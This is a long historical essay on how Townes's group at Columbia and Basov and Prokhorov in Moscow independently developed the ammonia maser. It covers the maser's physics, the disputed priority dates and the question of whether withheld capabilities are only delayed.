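# The independent invention of the maser in the United States and the Soviet Union, and whether withheld capabilities are only delayed

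## What is a maser, and what claim is it used to test?

A maser amplifies or generates microwaves by stimulated emission, in which an excited atom or molecule releases radiation when struck by radiation of the same frequency. The name is an acronym for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation, and the laser applies the same principle to light. Two groups of physicists developed the maser in the early 1950s. Charles Townes led one at Columbia University in New York, and Alexander Prokhorov and Nikolai Basov worked in the other at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow. Townes and Prokhorov first met in April 1955, at a Faraday Society meeting in England.

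Prokhorov had come to present a paper on the theory of what he called a molecular generator, at his first conference outside the communist countries. Townes, in the audience, had been working on the same device since 1951 and did not know that anyone in Moscow was too. *Convergence in Cold War Physics*, by the historians da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, takes the scene from Townes's 1999 memoir, in which he recalls getting up after the talk to say, "Well, that is very interesting, and we have one of these," and that it was working. But Soviet archives show that Basov and Prokhorov had known about the Columbia machine since the second half of 1954, when the journal with the American announcement reached them.

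Townes, Basov and Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Edlén, in his *Award ceremony speech*, described the work in New York and Moscow as simultaneous and independent. This seems to imply that if Townes had given up in 1952, the world would still have had the maser a little later, so his giving up would have changed little. The same reasoning applies to any invention, and it now matters most for artificial intelligence, when a company or a government considers holding back something it knows how to build. Judging this reasoning requires some idea of what both groups had found, and of how much had to be in place before either could find it.

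### How the ammonia maser works

Albert Einstein introduced the idea of stimulated emission in 1917. Physicists already knew that a molecule can absorb radiation and jump to a higher energy. Einstein found that the same radiation must also be able to make an already excited molecule drop to a lower energy and emit radiation. The emitted wave has the same frequency and phase as the wave that triggered it, so the two add up to a stronger one. For decades, as Edlén told his audience, this looked purely theoretical, because absorption exceeds stimulated emission under all normal conditions.

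An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and the nitrogen can sit on either side of the plane that the hydrogens form. Because the nitrogen can slip through that plane, the molecule has two energy levels very close together. The gap between them corresponds to a frequency ν of about 24 gigahertz, a microwave with a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres. A molecule that drops from the upper level to the lower gives off one quantum of energy, hν, where h is Planck's constant, and a molecule in the lower level can absorb the same amount. For a given wave, a molecule in the lower level is as likely to absorb a quantum as one in the upper level is to give one off. Absorption therefore wins when the lower level holds more molecules, and the gas amplifies the wave only when the upper level holds more.

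In a gas at temperature T, the upper energy level never holds more molecules than the lower one. The ratio of upper-level to lower-level molecules is e^(−hν/kT), where h is Planck's constant, ν is the microwave frequency and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 24 gigahertz and 300 kelvin (roughly room temperature), hν is 1.6 × 10⁻²³ joules and kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so hν/kT is about 0.004. For every 1,000 molecules in the lower level, there are about 996 in the upper one. A microwave passing through the gas therefore triggers about 996 emissions for every 1,000 absorptions and comes out slightly weaker.

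Heating the gas does not help. At ten times the temperature, there would be 999.6 molecules in the higher energy level for every 1,000 in the lower one, instead of 996, and no temperature would raise the number above 1,000. Townes told the Academy of Achievement that he had earlier dismissed molecules as a source of short waves because heating them enough to radiate strongly would break them apart. He then realized that this limit, which comes from the second law of thermodynamics, applies only to a gas in thermal equilibrium, and that a physicist need not leave the gas in equilibrium. The goal was a population inversion, a state in which more molecules occupy the higher of two energy levels than the lower.

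The ammonia maser achieves inversion crudely, by removing the lower-level molecules. A narrow beam of ammonia streams into a vacuum and passes between electrodes at several thousand volts. Suzuki (2012) derives how the field separates the molecules in *Maser*, a set of lecture notes. In a weak field, the upper level rises by μ²ε²/2A and the lower level falls by the same amount, where A is half the gap between the levels, ε is the strength of the electric field, and μ is the molecule's electric dipole moment. The field pushes each molecule towards lower energy, so upper-level molecules move to where the field is weak and lower-level molecules move to where it is strong. The electrodes make the field weakest along the axis of the beam, so upper-level molecules gather there and carry on, while the others veer off and the vacuum pumps remove them.

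Before sorting, 996 molecules can emit and 1,000 can absorb, a net surplus of 4 for absorption. After perfect sorting, only the 996 that can emit remain. Basov and Prokhorov at first wanted only a better instrument for studying the spectra of molecules. In January 1953 they estimated that sorting could make such an instrument up to a thousand times more sensitive.

Next the beam enters a resonant cavity, a metal cylinder about 12 centimetres long in which microwaves of the right frequency bounce back and forth. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Research Profile* of Townes stresses that exposing ammonia to microwaves would not have been enough without the cavity. A molecule travels at about 600 metres a second and crosses the cavity in a fifth of a millisecond, which is far too little time for it to emit spontaneously, so it gives up its energy only if a field in the cavity stimulates it.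 Some field is always present because anything at room temperature emits a little microwave noise. A few molecules drop to the lower level and strengthen the field. The stronger field makes the next molecules more likely to drop, and this feedback turns the device from an amplifier into a generator.

Whether the feedback gets anywhere depends on the losses. The cavity leaks energy into its walls and through the opening that lets the signal out. Shimoda, Wang and Townes worked out the balance in the Columbia Radiation Laboratory's *Collected Papers on the MASER* (1956). Suppose n excited molecules enter each second and the cavity holds an amount of energy W. While the field is weak, each molecule's chance of dropping is W/W_c, where W_c is a constant that depends on the size of the cavity and on the molecule's speed and dipole moment. Then:

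- power gained from the beam = n × hν × W/W_c
- power lost by the cavity = 2πν × W/Q

Q is the cavity's quality factor, a measure of how slowly it loses energy, and was around 10,000 in the Columbia experiments. W appears on both lines and cancels, so gain exceeds loss when n is greater than 2πW_c/(hQ), however weak the field is at first. The field then grows by itself, whereas below that threshold the noise never builds up. For two cavity designs, the Columbia physicists calculated thresholds of 4 × 10¹³ and 1 × 10¹³ molecules a second, and they estimated that their apparatus delivered about 5 × 10¹³.

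The growth stops because each molecule can give up only one quantum. A beam of 10¹³ excited molecules a second, each giving up 1.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, can yield at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so producing one watt would take about six billion such beams. A real maser extracts somewhat less than this maximum. If all the molecules moved at the same speed, about four in five would leave in the lower level when the beam is five times the threshold, according to the Columbia formula.

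Researchers wanted the ammonia maser for its precise, stable frequency, not its power. In the announcement that reached Moscow, Gordon, Zeiger and Townes (1954) reported observing spectral lines six to eight kilohertz wide at 24 gigahertz, a width of one part in three or four million. They expected the device to make a simple source of a very stable frequency.

Basov and Prokhorov had stated the same threshold condition in a paper they submitted in January 1954. They wrote that if the cavity loses less power than the molecules emit, the device excites itself, and the radiation grows until saturation stops it. They reached this condition from radio engineering, by analogy with the vacuum-tube oscillator. They also did the calculation for a beam of caesium fluoride, which would have produced 3.7-centimetre waves, and found that no cavity then available had a high enough Q for a beam of ordinary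 density. With such a beam, the device could amplify a signal but not generate one, so they concluded that they needed a denser beam.

### From one invention to a general claim

The maser is a standard candidate for what historians and sociologists of science call a multiple, a discovery or invention made independently by two or more people or groups. A singleton is one made by only a single person or group. The sociologists William Ogburn, Dorothy Thomas and Robert Merton made multiples a subject of study. The usual explanation of multiples appeals to prerequisites, the knowledge, equipment, money and demand that an invention requires. For the maser, these included Einstein's theory, molecular-beam techniques, microwave hardware from wartime radar, and armed forces willing to pay for shorter wavelengths.

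With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Separate groups, in New York and in Moscow, reached the maser at about the same time.
2. They did so because its prerequisites had come to exist in both places.
3. Other technologies behave in the same way.
4. Therefore a group that could build something, and abstains, only delays it.

The conclusion depends on the inevitability claim, the general thesis that someone will make an invention soon after its prerequisites exist, no matter who abstains. A group that abstains has a withheld capability, which is something it can do, or could soon do, but chooses not to build, release or publish.

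Each step is weaker than it looks, starting with the word "separate". Neither group knew of the other's project while it was forming its own, which is a real form of independence. But da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov show that the Moscow design combined published American ideas, including a proposal by George Newell and Robert Dicke at Princeton to replace a gas with a beam, and Harold Hughes's method of steering molecules with electric fields. Basov and Prokhorov would still have had those papers if Townes alone had stayed silent, but they might not have if American physicists in general had stopped publishing. So the case bears on what happens when one laboratory abstains, and much less on what happens when a whole country does.

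It is also debatable whether the two groups made the same thing. Columbia had a working oscillator in April 1954, when Moscow had a theory, some calculations and an apparatus that did not yet oscillate. *Bright Idea*, the American Institute of Physics' online history of the laser, dates the first Soviet maser to 1955. The concept of the maser is therefore a good example of multiple invention, but the working machine is a doubtful one, because by 1955 the Soviet physicists knew that a maser could work. Replicating a known result is usually easier than inventing, because nobody has to wonder whether the effort is hopeless. Townes's superiors at Columbia had recommended that he drop the project because its chances looked so poor.

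The appeal to prerequisites can also become true by definition. According to the American Institute of Physics, scientists could already have built a laser in the 1930s. They had the optical techniques and the theory, but no impetus to combine them. A defender of the inevitability claim can answer that this impetus was itself a missing prerequisite, which is reasonable, since demand is on the list. But if one may add a missing prerequisite whenever an invention fails to appear, no failure could ever count against the claim. The claim is testable only if someone can say, before knowing the outcome, what the prerequisites are and whether they are in place.

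The maser is a single case, chosen because it was invented independently twice, so it cannot show how often that happens. The gaps between co-inventors are also a poor guide to how long a rival would take if it heard nothing. They are short partly because a second group counts as an independent inventor only if it succeeds before hearing about the first, which excludes many long gaps. Columbia's announcement appeared in July 1954 and reached Moscow before the end of the year. Basov and Prokhorov had submitted their own paper that January. Had they been a year slower, they would have read about the maser in an American journal, and historians would not call it a coinvention.

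The conclusion concerns a group that has a capability and keeps it secret. Both groups of maser inventors published, and Townes persisted against advice, so we can't observe what would have happened if Columbia had built its oscillator and kept it secret. The best evidence is the Soviet paper of January 1954, which shows that at least the idea was already being developed elsewhere.

### What "only delayed" can mean

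Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is ambiguous, because "delayed" can mean that the capability arrives eventually, that it arrives soon, or that the delay is worth little. These claims need different evidence, and the first could be true while the other two are false.

Of these claims, the claim that a capability eventually arrives is the easiest to believe and the hardest to test. The best evidence for it would be inventions that one party kept secret and another later found without help from leaks. Evidence against it would include techniques that died with their inventors and that nobody recovered, or devices that people could have built for centuries but never did. Even then, a believer could reply that more time is needed, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Without a deadline, the claim is also of little use to anyone who has to decide what to do this year.

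The claim that others will soon match a withheld capability is more interesting than the claim that they eventually will, because it can be wrong. One way to measure "soon" is the annual chance of rediscovery, the probability that another group makes a given discovery in a given year if no one has yet published it. If that chance stays at 50%, a withheld capability has an even chance of remaining unmatched for one year. If it stays at 2%, the capability has an even chance of remaining unmatched for 34 years. Rediscovery is certain in the long run in both cases, so someone who knows only that it will happen eventually cannot tell which case applies.

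Testing whether rivals soon match a withheld capability would require a list of things that somebody withheld. Each would have to be followed until another group matched it or until the present day, so that unmatched cases are counted too. Short intervals would support the claim, while long ones would count against it. A finding that rivals mostly caught up after a leak or an announcement would also count against it, since that would be replication. If the American Institute of Physics is right about the 1930s, scientists could have built the laser more than twenty years before they did, and no rival was withholding it.

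Whether the delay is worth anything depends on what people do in the meantime, and has little to do with invention itself. Evidence that it is worth little could include cases where the capability later arrived in the same form, in a world no better prepared for it, or where the group that held back merely handed the lead to someone less careful. The delay is worth more if people use the time to build a defence or agree on rules, or if one group's restraint persuades others to hold back too. In that last case, the delay might grow much longer than anyone had estimated from the rival's progress. But delay also postpones whatever good the capability does.

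The maser offers little evidence on this last point. By 1964 radio astronomers were using masers as extremely sensitive receivers, and Edlén assured his audience in Stockholm that the laser "death ray" was a myth. A few more years without the maser would have hindered the astronomers somewhat, and it is hard to name anyone the delay would have protected.

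## Who thought of the maser and who built it, and when?

The first idea for the maser, the first public description, the first publication and the first working device came in different years, although two groups are said to have reached the maser at about the same time. Joseph Weber, an American engineer who never tried to build a maser, was the first to have the idea and to describe it in public. Townes's group at Columbia built the first working maser. Basov and Prokhorov submitted the first paper on a maser that would generate waves by itself.

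The dates matter to the general argument because the gaps between them are the only measure, in the maser's case, of how long a rival takes. Moscow published three months after Columbia, but had the idea more than two and a half years after Columbia did.

### Weber and Dicke

From 1945 to 1948 Weber ran the electronic countermeasures section of the US Navy's Bureau of Ships. The section had to detect an adversary's radio and radar signals, which requires an amplifier that adds very little noise. In Bromberg's *Interview of Joseph Weber* (1983), Weber recalls leaving the Navy for a professorship at the University of Maryland, which suggested that he take a doctorate nearby. No neighbouring university offered one in electrical engineering, so he looked for a place in physics. He asked George Gamow, at George Washington University, for a research problem involving microwaves. Gamow, one of the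 physicists who predicted the cosmic microwave background, had none to suggest.

Weber enrolled at the Catholic University of America instead, and in the 1948–49 academic year he attended Karl Herzfeld's weekly class on atomic physics. One lecture covered Einstein's 1917 paper and stimulated emission. Weber recalled realizing during the lecture that stimulated emission could amplify microwaves.

He pursued the idea alone, and nobody else at either university was working on anything like it. His thesis was on a different subject, a chemical reaction that turns ordinary ammonia into ammonia containing deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. In 1951 he submitted a summary of his idea to a conference on electron tubes, and gave the talk in Ottawa in June 1952. Herbert Reich, a Yale engineer who edited a journal on electron devices for the Institute of Radio Engineers, then asked to print the summary,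 which appeared in June 1953.

The date of 1948–49 rests on Weber's memory of a lecture 34 years earlier, and the oldest document he mentions is the summary of 1951. The idea he had in the lecture room was probably incomplete. An amplifier needs a population inversion, and according to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, Weber began investigating how the device might work after he heard that Edward Purcell and Robert Pound had produced one at Harvard in 1950. They used a crystal of lithium fluoride, whose nuclei act as small magnets. In a magnetic field, slightly more of these magnets point along the field, the lower energy level, than against it. Purcell and Pound reversed the field faster than the nuclei could turn, so the majority then pointed against it, in the upper level. Weber, however, remembered working on his amplifier from the day of the lecture. Both accounts could be right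 if he had the principle by 1949 and learned how to get an inversion a year or two later.

The amplifier Weber described would have been very weak. For ammonia gas at 30 gigahertz and a pressure of 0.01 torr (about 1/76,000 of an atmosphere), he estimated a gain of around 0.02 decibels per metre. A signal would gain about half a percent in power over one metre and need 150 metres to double. The gain would also fade as the molecules returned to their normal distribution, unless something kept restoring the inversion. Weber did not take the idea further. According to Invention & Technology, he wanted only to amplify radiation, not to generate it, so he saw no need to trap the waves and use them again.

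Trapping the waves in a cavity would have helped Weber, but probably not enough. In a cavity with a quality factor of 10,000, like the ones at Columbia, a wave travels about 20 metres, bouncing back and forth, before the walls absorb most of its energy. By a rough calculation, Weber's gas would have added only about a tenth as much energy as the walls absorbed. To make an oscillator, he would have needed a better supply of excited molecules as well as a cavity.

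The microwave engineers Rudolf Kompfner and John Pierce showed interest in Weber's talk at Ottawa. Weber believed the talk led Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, to begin its own work on the subject. He had no letters at hand to prove it, and Kompfner had died by the time Bromberg asked.

Robert Dicke, the Princeton physicist who had proposed replacing a gas with a beam, was also thinking about how to get strong radiation out of molecules. In a 1954 paper he considered molecules that emit in step. N molecules emitting independently give off N times as much power as one, but if they emit in step, the heights of their waves add up and the power can grow as N². Molecules prepared this way could emit strongly without a wave to stimulate them, even though a single excited molecule hardly ever emits spontaneously at microwave frequencies.

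This way of getting microwaves from molecules differs from the maser's, so Dicke is better described as having worked on a related idea than as one of the maser's inventors. The American Institute of Physics notes that neither he nor Weber tried to build a device. Dicke later came closer to inventing the laser, the maser's successor, when he wrote down an idea for an infrared maser in February 1956. He patented the idea but did not develop it.

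### The Columbia project

Townes had also worked on radar during the war, at Bell Laboratories. In 1948 he moved to Columbia, where the armed services paid for a laboratory that had developed radar tubes. In 1950 the Office of Naval Research, which funded much of American physics at the time, had him assemble a group of experts to look for a way to generate millimetre waves. The armed forces wanted radar compact enough for tanks, submarines and missiles. Physicists wanted millimetre waves because most molecules absorb microwaves most strongly in that range. The usual vacuum tubes were little help because their working parts have to shrink with the wavelength, and a tiny tube is hard to machine and even harder to keep cool.

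The group was due to meet in Washington on 26 April 1951, and it had no good scheme to discuss. Townes woke early and sat on a bench in Franklin Park, as Price and Genzel (2016) retell in *Charles H. Townes*. He was thinking about how hard it was to make small parts accurately. In a recollection that the American Institute of Physics reproduces, he says he realized that atoms and molecules are already small, accurate parts. Their drawback was that they give off little energy. Townes knew about the inversion at Harvard, and from radar he knew circuits that feed part of their output back into their input. He combined the two by imagining excited molecules inside a resonant cavity, which would supply the feedback that Weber's amplifier lacked.

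Townes thought this too speculative to mention at the meeting, but he wrote it down, and da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov date his first notes on the maser to that morning. His date therefore has better support than Weber's, which depends on memory alone.

Back in New York, Townes recruited Herbert Zeiger, a postdoctoral fellow, and James Gordon, a graduate student who made the device his thesis project. They began detailed calculations in the autumn of 1951. The first plan was to use ammonia containing deuterium to generate waves half a millimetre long. Then Zeiger and another member of the group, George Dousmanis, calculated that a cavity for such short waves would lose its energy too quickly. Townes switched to ordinary ammonia and waves of 1.25 centimetres, 25 times as long.

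These figures come from Invention & Technology, but da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov give the original wavelength as 5 millimetres. Half a millimetre is more likely, because vacuum tubes could already produce steady waves down to about 3 millimetres and a 5-millimetre source would have given the Navy little that it lacked.

The longer wavelength made the experiment feasible because the cavity would hold its energy better and Gordon and Zeiger could use detectors and waveguides already on sale. But generators for 1.25-centimetre waves were also on sale, because wartime engineers had built radar at that wavelength. So Townes had set aside the Navy's purpose in convening his group, and his device could now do no more for that purpose than prove the principle.

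Zeiger and Gordon started building the maser in early 1952. The cavity was ready by February 1953, when Zeiger's fellowship was ending. He left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gordon carried on alone under Townes's direction. During 1953 they also set a more modest goal, describing the apparatus as a spectrometer and amplifier so that Gordon would have something to put in his thesis if it never oscillated.

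Townes's superiors Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch wanted the project stopped, and their doubts deserved attention. Rabi's group at Columbia had developed molecular beams into a precise way of measuring the magnetism of nuclei, so he knew at least as much as anyone about the technique the maser depended on. He also had little interest in the subject. Townes recalled that Rabi thought of molecules as chemistry, too complicated to be fundamental, and had hired him mainly because the microwave laboratory needed some notable research. Rabi and Kusch could press Townes to stop, but they would have struggled to make him, because he had been a full professor since 1950 and, as Price and Genzel record, headed the physics department from 1952 to 1955. A junior researcher with the same idea might well have had to give it up.

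At the end of 1953 Gordon got the apparatus to amplify microwaves fed in from outside, but it produced none on its own. By April 1954 he had improved it enough to oscillate, or produce microwaves with no microwave input, and he interrupted a seminar to announce it. Invention & Technology puts the output at about a hundredth of a microwatt. This may be too high, because the beam that the laboratory later described, with 5 × 10¹³ excited molecules a second, could not have yielded even a tenth of that.

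The two steps explain why some sources date the maser to 1953 and others to 1954. The 1953 date is defensible because a device that amplifies by stimulated emission is already a maser. April 1954 is better for a comparison with Moscow, where the aim by then was to build a generator and the dated reports of a working device concern oscillation.

Columbia's success became public within weeks. *The 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Karlov and Krokhin, 1965) dates the first report to May 1954, and the letter in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, followed in July. Bloembergen notes in *Physical Review Records the Birth of the Laser Era* that the letter still called the device a "molecular microwave oscillator". The word "maser" first appeared in a title in the journal in 1955, with the full paper.

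For the three years before that, Townes had published nothing about his idea in a journal, but he had not kept it secret. The laboratory's quarterly bulletin carried progress reports, which anyone could read in Columbia's library. But da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found no sign that the physicists in Moscow knew of these reports.

### The Moscow project

Prokhorov was also looking for a source of short microwaves, and he began with a particle accelerator. Electrons that travel in a circle at nearly the speed of light give off radiation. This was a nuisance for nuclear physicists because it drained energy from their beams, but in 1948 Prokhorov set out to learn whether it could be useful. He was thinking of the same N² effect that Dicke would later apply to molecules, because electrons radiate in step when they are packed into a tight bunch rather than spread evenly around the ring.

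Vladimir Veksler, the head of a neighbouring laboratory, gave Prokhorov a small accelerator, which Prokhorov converted so that the electrons circulated in three bunches. He measured about a millionth of a watt of radiation at wavelengths of 2 and 3 centimetres. He estimated that a synchrotron could produce between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a watt at wavelengths between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, which hardly any other source could match. But the machine was bulky, and its radiation was too weak and irregular for a practical generator. The authorities classified the work because accelerators belonged to the atomic bomb project, and Prokhorov published it only in 1956.

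Historians and Prokhorov disagree about whether Basov worked on the synchrotron project. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov write that Basov joined it in the autumn of 1948, as a second-year student working as an engineering assistant. But Prokhorov told Alexei Kojevnikov and Maria Mokrova, who interviewed him in 2000 and 2001, that Basov had not worked on the accelerator and that Prokhorov's helper there was Alexander Barchukov. The interviews appeared as Prokhorov, Kojevnikov and Mokrova (2003), in *Нельзя заставлять ученого заниматься тем, чем он не хочет* ("You can't make a scientist do what he doesn't want to do"). At the time of the interviews, Prokhorov was in his eighties and recalling events from half a century earlier, so his memory is a doubtful guide to exact dates as well.

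After defending his dissertation on the synchrotron in 1951, Prokhorov turned to microwave spectroscopy, which identifies molecules and measures their structure by the microwaves they absorb. The field was flourishing in the United States and barely existed in the Soviet Union. Like Townes, he met opposition from colleagues. Some saw no practical use in the subject and had him called before the institute's Communist Party committee. By Prokhorov's account, the committee left him alone after Grigory Landsberg, an authority on optics, spoke up for the work.

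Getting equipment was slow. Soviet factories still made radar tubes that the armed forces no longer needed, so Prokhorov could order them new, but his group had to build nearly everything else. He brought a lathe into the laboratory, which annoyed many people at the institute, and found a good mechanic to build the spectroscope. About fifteen people worked on it in five rooms.

Their first tube covered wavelengths from 5 down to 2.6 centimetres. With its second harmonic, a weaker wave of half the length, they could reach 1.3 centimetres, still slightly too long for ammonia, which absorbs at 1.25 centimetres. American physicists could buy surplus radar sets that worked at that wavelength. The tube's limited range may be why Basov and Prokhorov did their early calculations for caesium fluoride, whose 3.7-centimetre line it could easily cover.

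On 22 and 23 January 1953 Basov and Prokhorov presented their plans at a classified conference on the magnetic moments of nuclei. They proposed to send a beam of molecules through a cavity and measure how much microwave radiation it absorbed. In a gas, molecules moving towards the wave and away from it absorb at slightly different frequencies, which broadens each spectral line. Basov and Prokhorov expected a beam to narrow a line from about 60 kilohertz to 8. But a beam holds few molecules and so absorbs little, which they planned to make up for by sorting the beam and keeping only the molecules in the lower energy level.

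Basov and Prokhorov then pointed out that one could do the reverse and keep only the upper-level molecules. An incoming microwave would stimulate these molecules, and the instrument would record an emission spectrum instead of an absorption spectrum. If the quality factor of the cavity was high enough, nearly every molecule would emit. This design had most of the elements of a maser, including the inversion, the stimulated emission and the cavity. But in the text of January 1953, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov report it, they described the device as a spectroscope and did not write that it could amplify or generate a wave.

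The generator appears in an extended version of the same work, which they finished around the end of 1953. The journal's submission date is 19 January 1954, though according to some accounts they sent it in December and resubmitted it after a small numerical correction. It was published in the October 1954 issue of the Soviet *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Physics* (JETP). JETP's *Golden Pages* (2014) credits this paper and a second one, from 1955, with a new principle for generating radiation.

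The second paper proposed a way to get an inversion without sorting a beam, using molecules with three energy levels. A strong auxiliary wave lifts molecules from the lowest level to the highest until the two hold equal numbers. Depending on how the levels are spaced, the highest level can then hold more molecules than the middle one, or the middle one more than the lowest, and either case is an inversion. Later masers made of solid crystals used the same principle.

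By October 1954 Basov and Prokhorov had read Columbia's letter but did not yet have a working generator. That month they gave their first talk devoted to the molecular generator, at a meeting of the Soviet society for radio engineering, and criticised the American theory. The Columbia physicists had measured a spectral line 6 to 8 kilohertz wide, but had calculated a width of 4 kilohertz because they assumed that the width depends on how long a molecule spends in the cavity. Basov corrected them, explaining that in a strong field a molecule drops to the lower level well before it leaves, and this shorter time makes the line wider. He estimated a width of 7 kilohertz, which agreed with the measurement.

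Basov and Prokhorov claimed priority in their 1955 review, *Молекулярный генератор и усилитель* ("Molecular generator and amplifier"). They wrote that they had pointed out the possibility of a molecular generator in their 1954 paper, and that an American group had independently reported building one a little later. That order is correct only if their paper is dated by its submission, because Columbia's letter was published in July 1954 and their paper in October. The review reports no working generator in Moscow.

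Basov had been improving the cavity and the sorting electrodes since 1954, and the American Institute of Physics dates the first Soviet maser to 1955, without giving a month. The exact month matters little for priority, because the Soviet physicists never claimed that their maser oscillated before Columbia's. Even in their proud announcement of the Nobel Prize to Soviet physicists, Karlov and Krokhin credited Townes with the first successful experiment.

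### Did Basov and Prokhorov announce the maser in May 1952?

Many accounts say the Soviet group started much earlier. MEPhI's *Laser Beams*, from the Moscow university where Basov studied, says he and Prokhorov told a national conference on radio spectroscopy in May 1952 that stimulated emission could be used for amplification. Photonics Expo (2016), a Moscow trade fair, gives the same month in its biography of Prokhorov. If they are right, the Soviet announcement came a month before Weber's talk in Ottawa and two years before Columbia's first report, and the usual story of an American lead is right only about who built the first maser.

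The best evidence against a May 1952 announcement is the text of January 1953. If Basov and Prokhorov had already announced an amplifier or generator, it is odd that eight months later they described the same sorted beam in the same cavity and left out its most striking use. They may have left it out because the January conference was about nuclear moments, and the text doesn't show everything they had thought of. But the earlier date would then need support from another 1952 document. The one laboratory report from that year that da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov cite, dated February, concerns the construction of a spectroscope. They also say that Basov and Prokhorov did not present even the molecular-beam spectroscope until January 1953.

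The Soviet physicists' failure to mention a talk in May 1952 also counts against that date, though less than it might seem. They were claiming priority over the Americans in their 1955 review, so it was an obvious place to mention an earlier talk, but they cited only the 1954 paper. However, they also left out the conference of January 1953, which certainly took place. That conference was classified, and secrecy could also have kept them from mentioning an earlier talk.

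Secrecy cannot explain why Karlov and Krokhin mentioned no earlier lecture in 1965. They were by then free to name the January 1953 conference, and they called Basov and Prokhorov's talk there the pair's first lecture on the subject. They were celebrating the two laureates in a Soviet journal, so they had good reason to mention an earlier lecture if they knew of one. They also credited the talk with more than da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov did, writing that it included all the basic ideas of the quantum generator. That description is fair if it means that each of the ideas was present, but less fair if it means that Basov and Prokhorov had already combined them.

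Prokhorov's late interview suggests how the steps became blurred, though it doesn't settle the question. He recalled that they moved to beams to get narrower lines, realised that they could select the excited molecules, and saw that this gave them an amplifier. He said that, as a radio man, he understood immediately that any amplifier can also be made to generate. In the documents, however, the generator appears up to eleven months after the selected molecules.

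Weaker evidence supports the year 1952, but not the month of May. An album from the Lebedev Physical Institute dates Basov and Prokhorov's theoretical analysis to that year. According to the publisher's description of Basov (2025), a recent collection of his papers in *Русские открытия ХХ века* ("Russian discoveries of the twentieth century"), Basov made his discovery in 1952 while still a graduate student. Kompanets (2022), a physicist at the Lebedev Institute, writes that the two prepared their report in 1952 and delivered it in January 1953, which fits the documents.

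Basov and Prokhorov had very likely worked out the sorted beam and its stimulated emission by the end of 1952, and later writers who knew what these ideas led to could call that the invention of the maser. This is probably where the year 1952 comes from. The month may come from a talk on spectroscopy that they may have given at a conference in May. But the earliest evidence that they meant to generate microwaves is from the end of 1953, and that is the date to use unless someone finds a programme, an abstract or notes from the spring of 1952.

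### The Nobel Prize and the four dates

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize on 29 October 1964, half to Townes and a quarter each to Basov and Prokhorov. The citation was for fundamental work in quantum electronics that led to both masers and lasers. By then the Soviet physicists had added the three-level method of 1955, and in 1958 Prokhorov had proposed an open resonator, which became important for lasers, and Basov had proposed using semiconductors. A committee could reasonably honour all this work without deciding who was first in 1954, so the prize does not prove that the two groups invented the maser simultaneously, although it is often taken as proof.

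Weber received no share of the prize, although he had spoken about amplification by stimulated emission before any of the three winners. Ali Javan, a former student of Townes who later built the first gas laser, gave a reason that would apply to Weber. In a comment reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, he argues that an achievement requires originality and carrying the work through, and that saying something first is not enough. That is a sensible rule for prizes, but Weber reached the idea without the laureates, so he counts as much as they do in judging whether others would have had it anyway.

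Counting Weber, three parties had the idea, about two to three years apart. Between 22 and 31 months passed from Herzfeld's lecture to Townes's idea on the bench in Franklin Park, depending on when in the academic year Herzfeld gave the lecture, and about 32 more passed before the generator appeared in Moscow. The second interval is the best estimate from the maser's history of how long a rival needs to reach an idea that nobody has announced. It assumes that Basov and Prokhorov did not get the idea from Weber's paper, which came out in June 1953.

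The three-month gap between the two groups' publications is much weaker evidence about this. The gap is so short partly because Townes waited for a working device before he wrote to a journal, while Basov and Prokhorov published a proposal. If Townes had published his notes in 1951, the gap would have been more than three years, and the Soviet paper might not have counted as an independent invention.

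Columbia seems to have been the only laboratory close to building a maser in 1953. Bloembergen, who in 1956 proposed a maser made from a solid crystal, wrote that before 1955 there was virtually no known competition apart from the independent effort in Moscow. If Townes had given in to Rabi and Kusch, the first working maser would probably have been the Soviet one of 1955, 9 to 20 months after Gordon's. It might have come even later, because Basov would not have known that somebody had already succeeded.

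| Event | Weber | Townes's group | Basov and Prokhorov | Columbia's lead over Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | 1948–49 from memory, 1951 in writing | 26 April 1951 | Generator: end of 1953. Spectroscope using stimulated emission: by January 1953 | About 2 years 8 months, to the generator |
| First public statement | June 1952 | May 1954 | October 1954 | About 5 months |
| First publication | June 1953 | July 1954 | October 1954, submitted in January | 3 months |
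| First working device | None | Amplifier: end of 1953. Oscillator: April 1954 | 1955 | 9 to 20 months, from the oscillator |
| Time from idea to working device | None built | 3 years, to the oscillator | 1 to 2 years, from the generator idea | Not applicable |

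## How independent were the American and Soviet efforts?

The 32 months between Townes's idea and the Moscow generator tell us how long a rival needs only if the Soviet group had heard nothing about the work at Columbia. Columbia certainly heard nothing from Moscow. Basov and Prokhorov gave their January 1953 talk at a classified conference, and the text stayed in an archive until the Lebedev Institute printed it in 1997. Their first paper came out six months after Gordon's machine first oscillated.

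The independence of the Soviet effort is harder to prove, because Soviet physicists read American journals closely. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found no reference to the Columbia project in Basov and Prokhorov's documents before the second half of 1954, and regular references after that. Basov and Prokhorov also took almost two years after the January talk to produce a full theory of the generator, then hurried it into print once they had read the Columbia group's letter. If they had known of a rival in 1953, they would probably have hurried then.

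Even in 1956, physicists in Moscow had a poor idea of how the Americans had worked. That June the leading Soviet theorist Vitaly Ginzburg reviewed Basov's doctoral thesis on the maser (the review is reprinted in Berezanskaya, Lukichev and Shaulskaya, *Nikolai Gennadievich Basov*, 2022). Ginzburg believed that the Americans had found the generator by accident while studying another device, and that Basov had begun with the idea of the generator itself. This is nearly the reverse of what happened. Townes wanted a generator from the start, while Basov and Prokhorov came to theirs through their work on the spectroscope.

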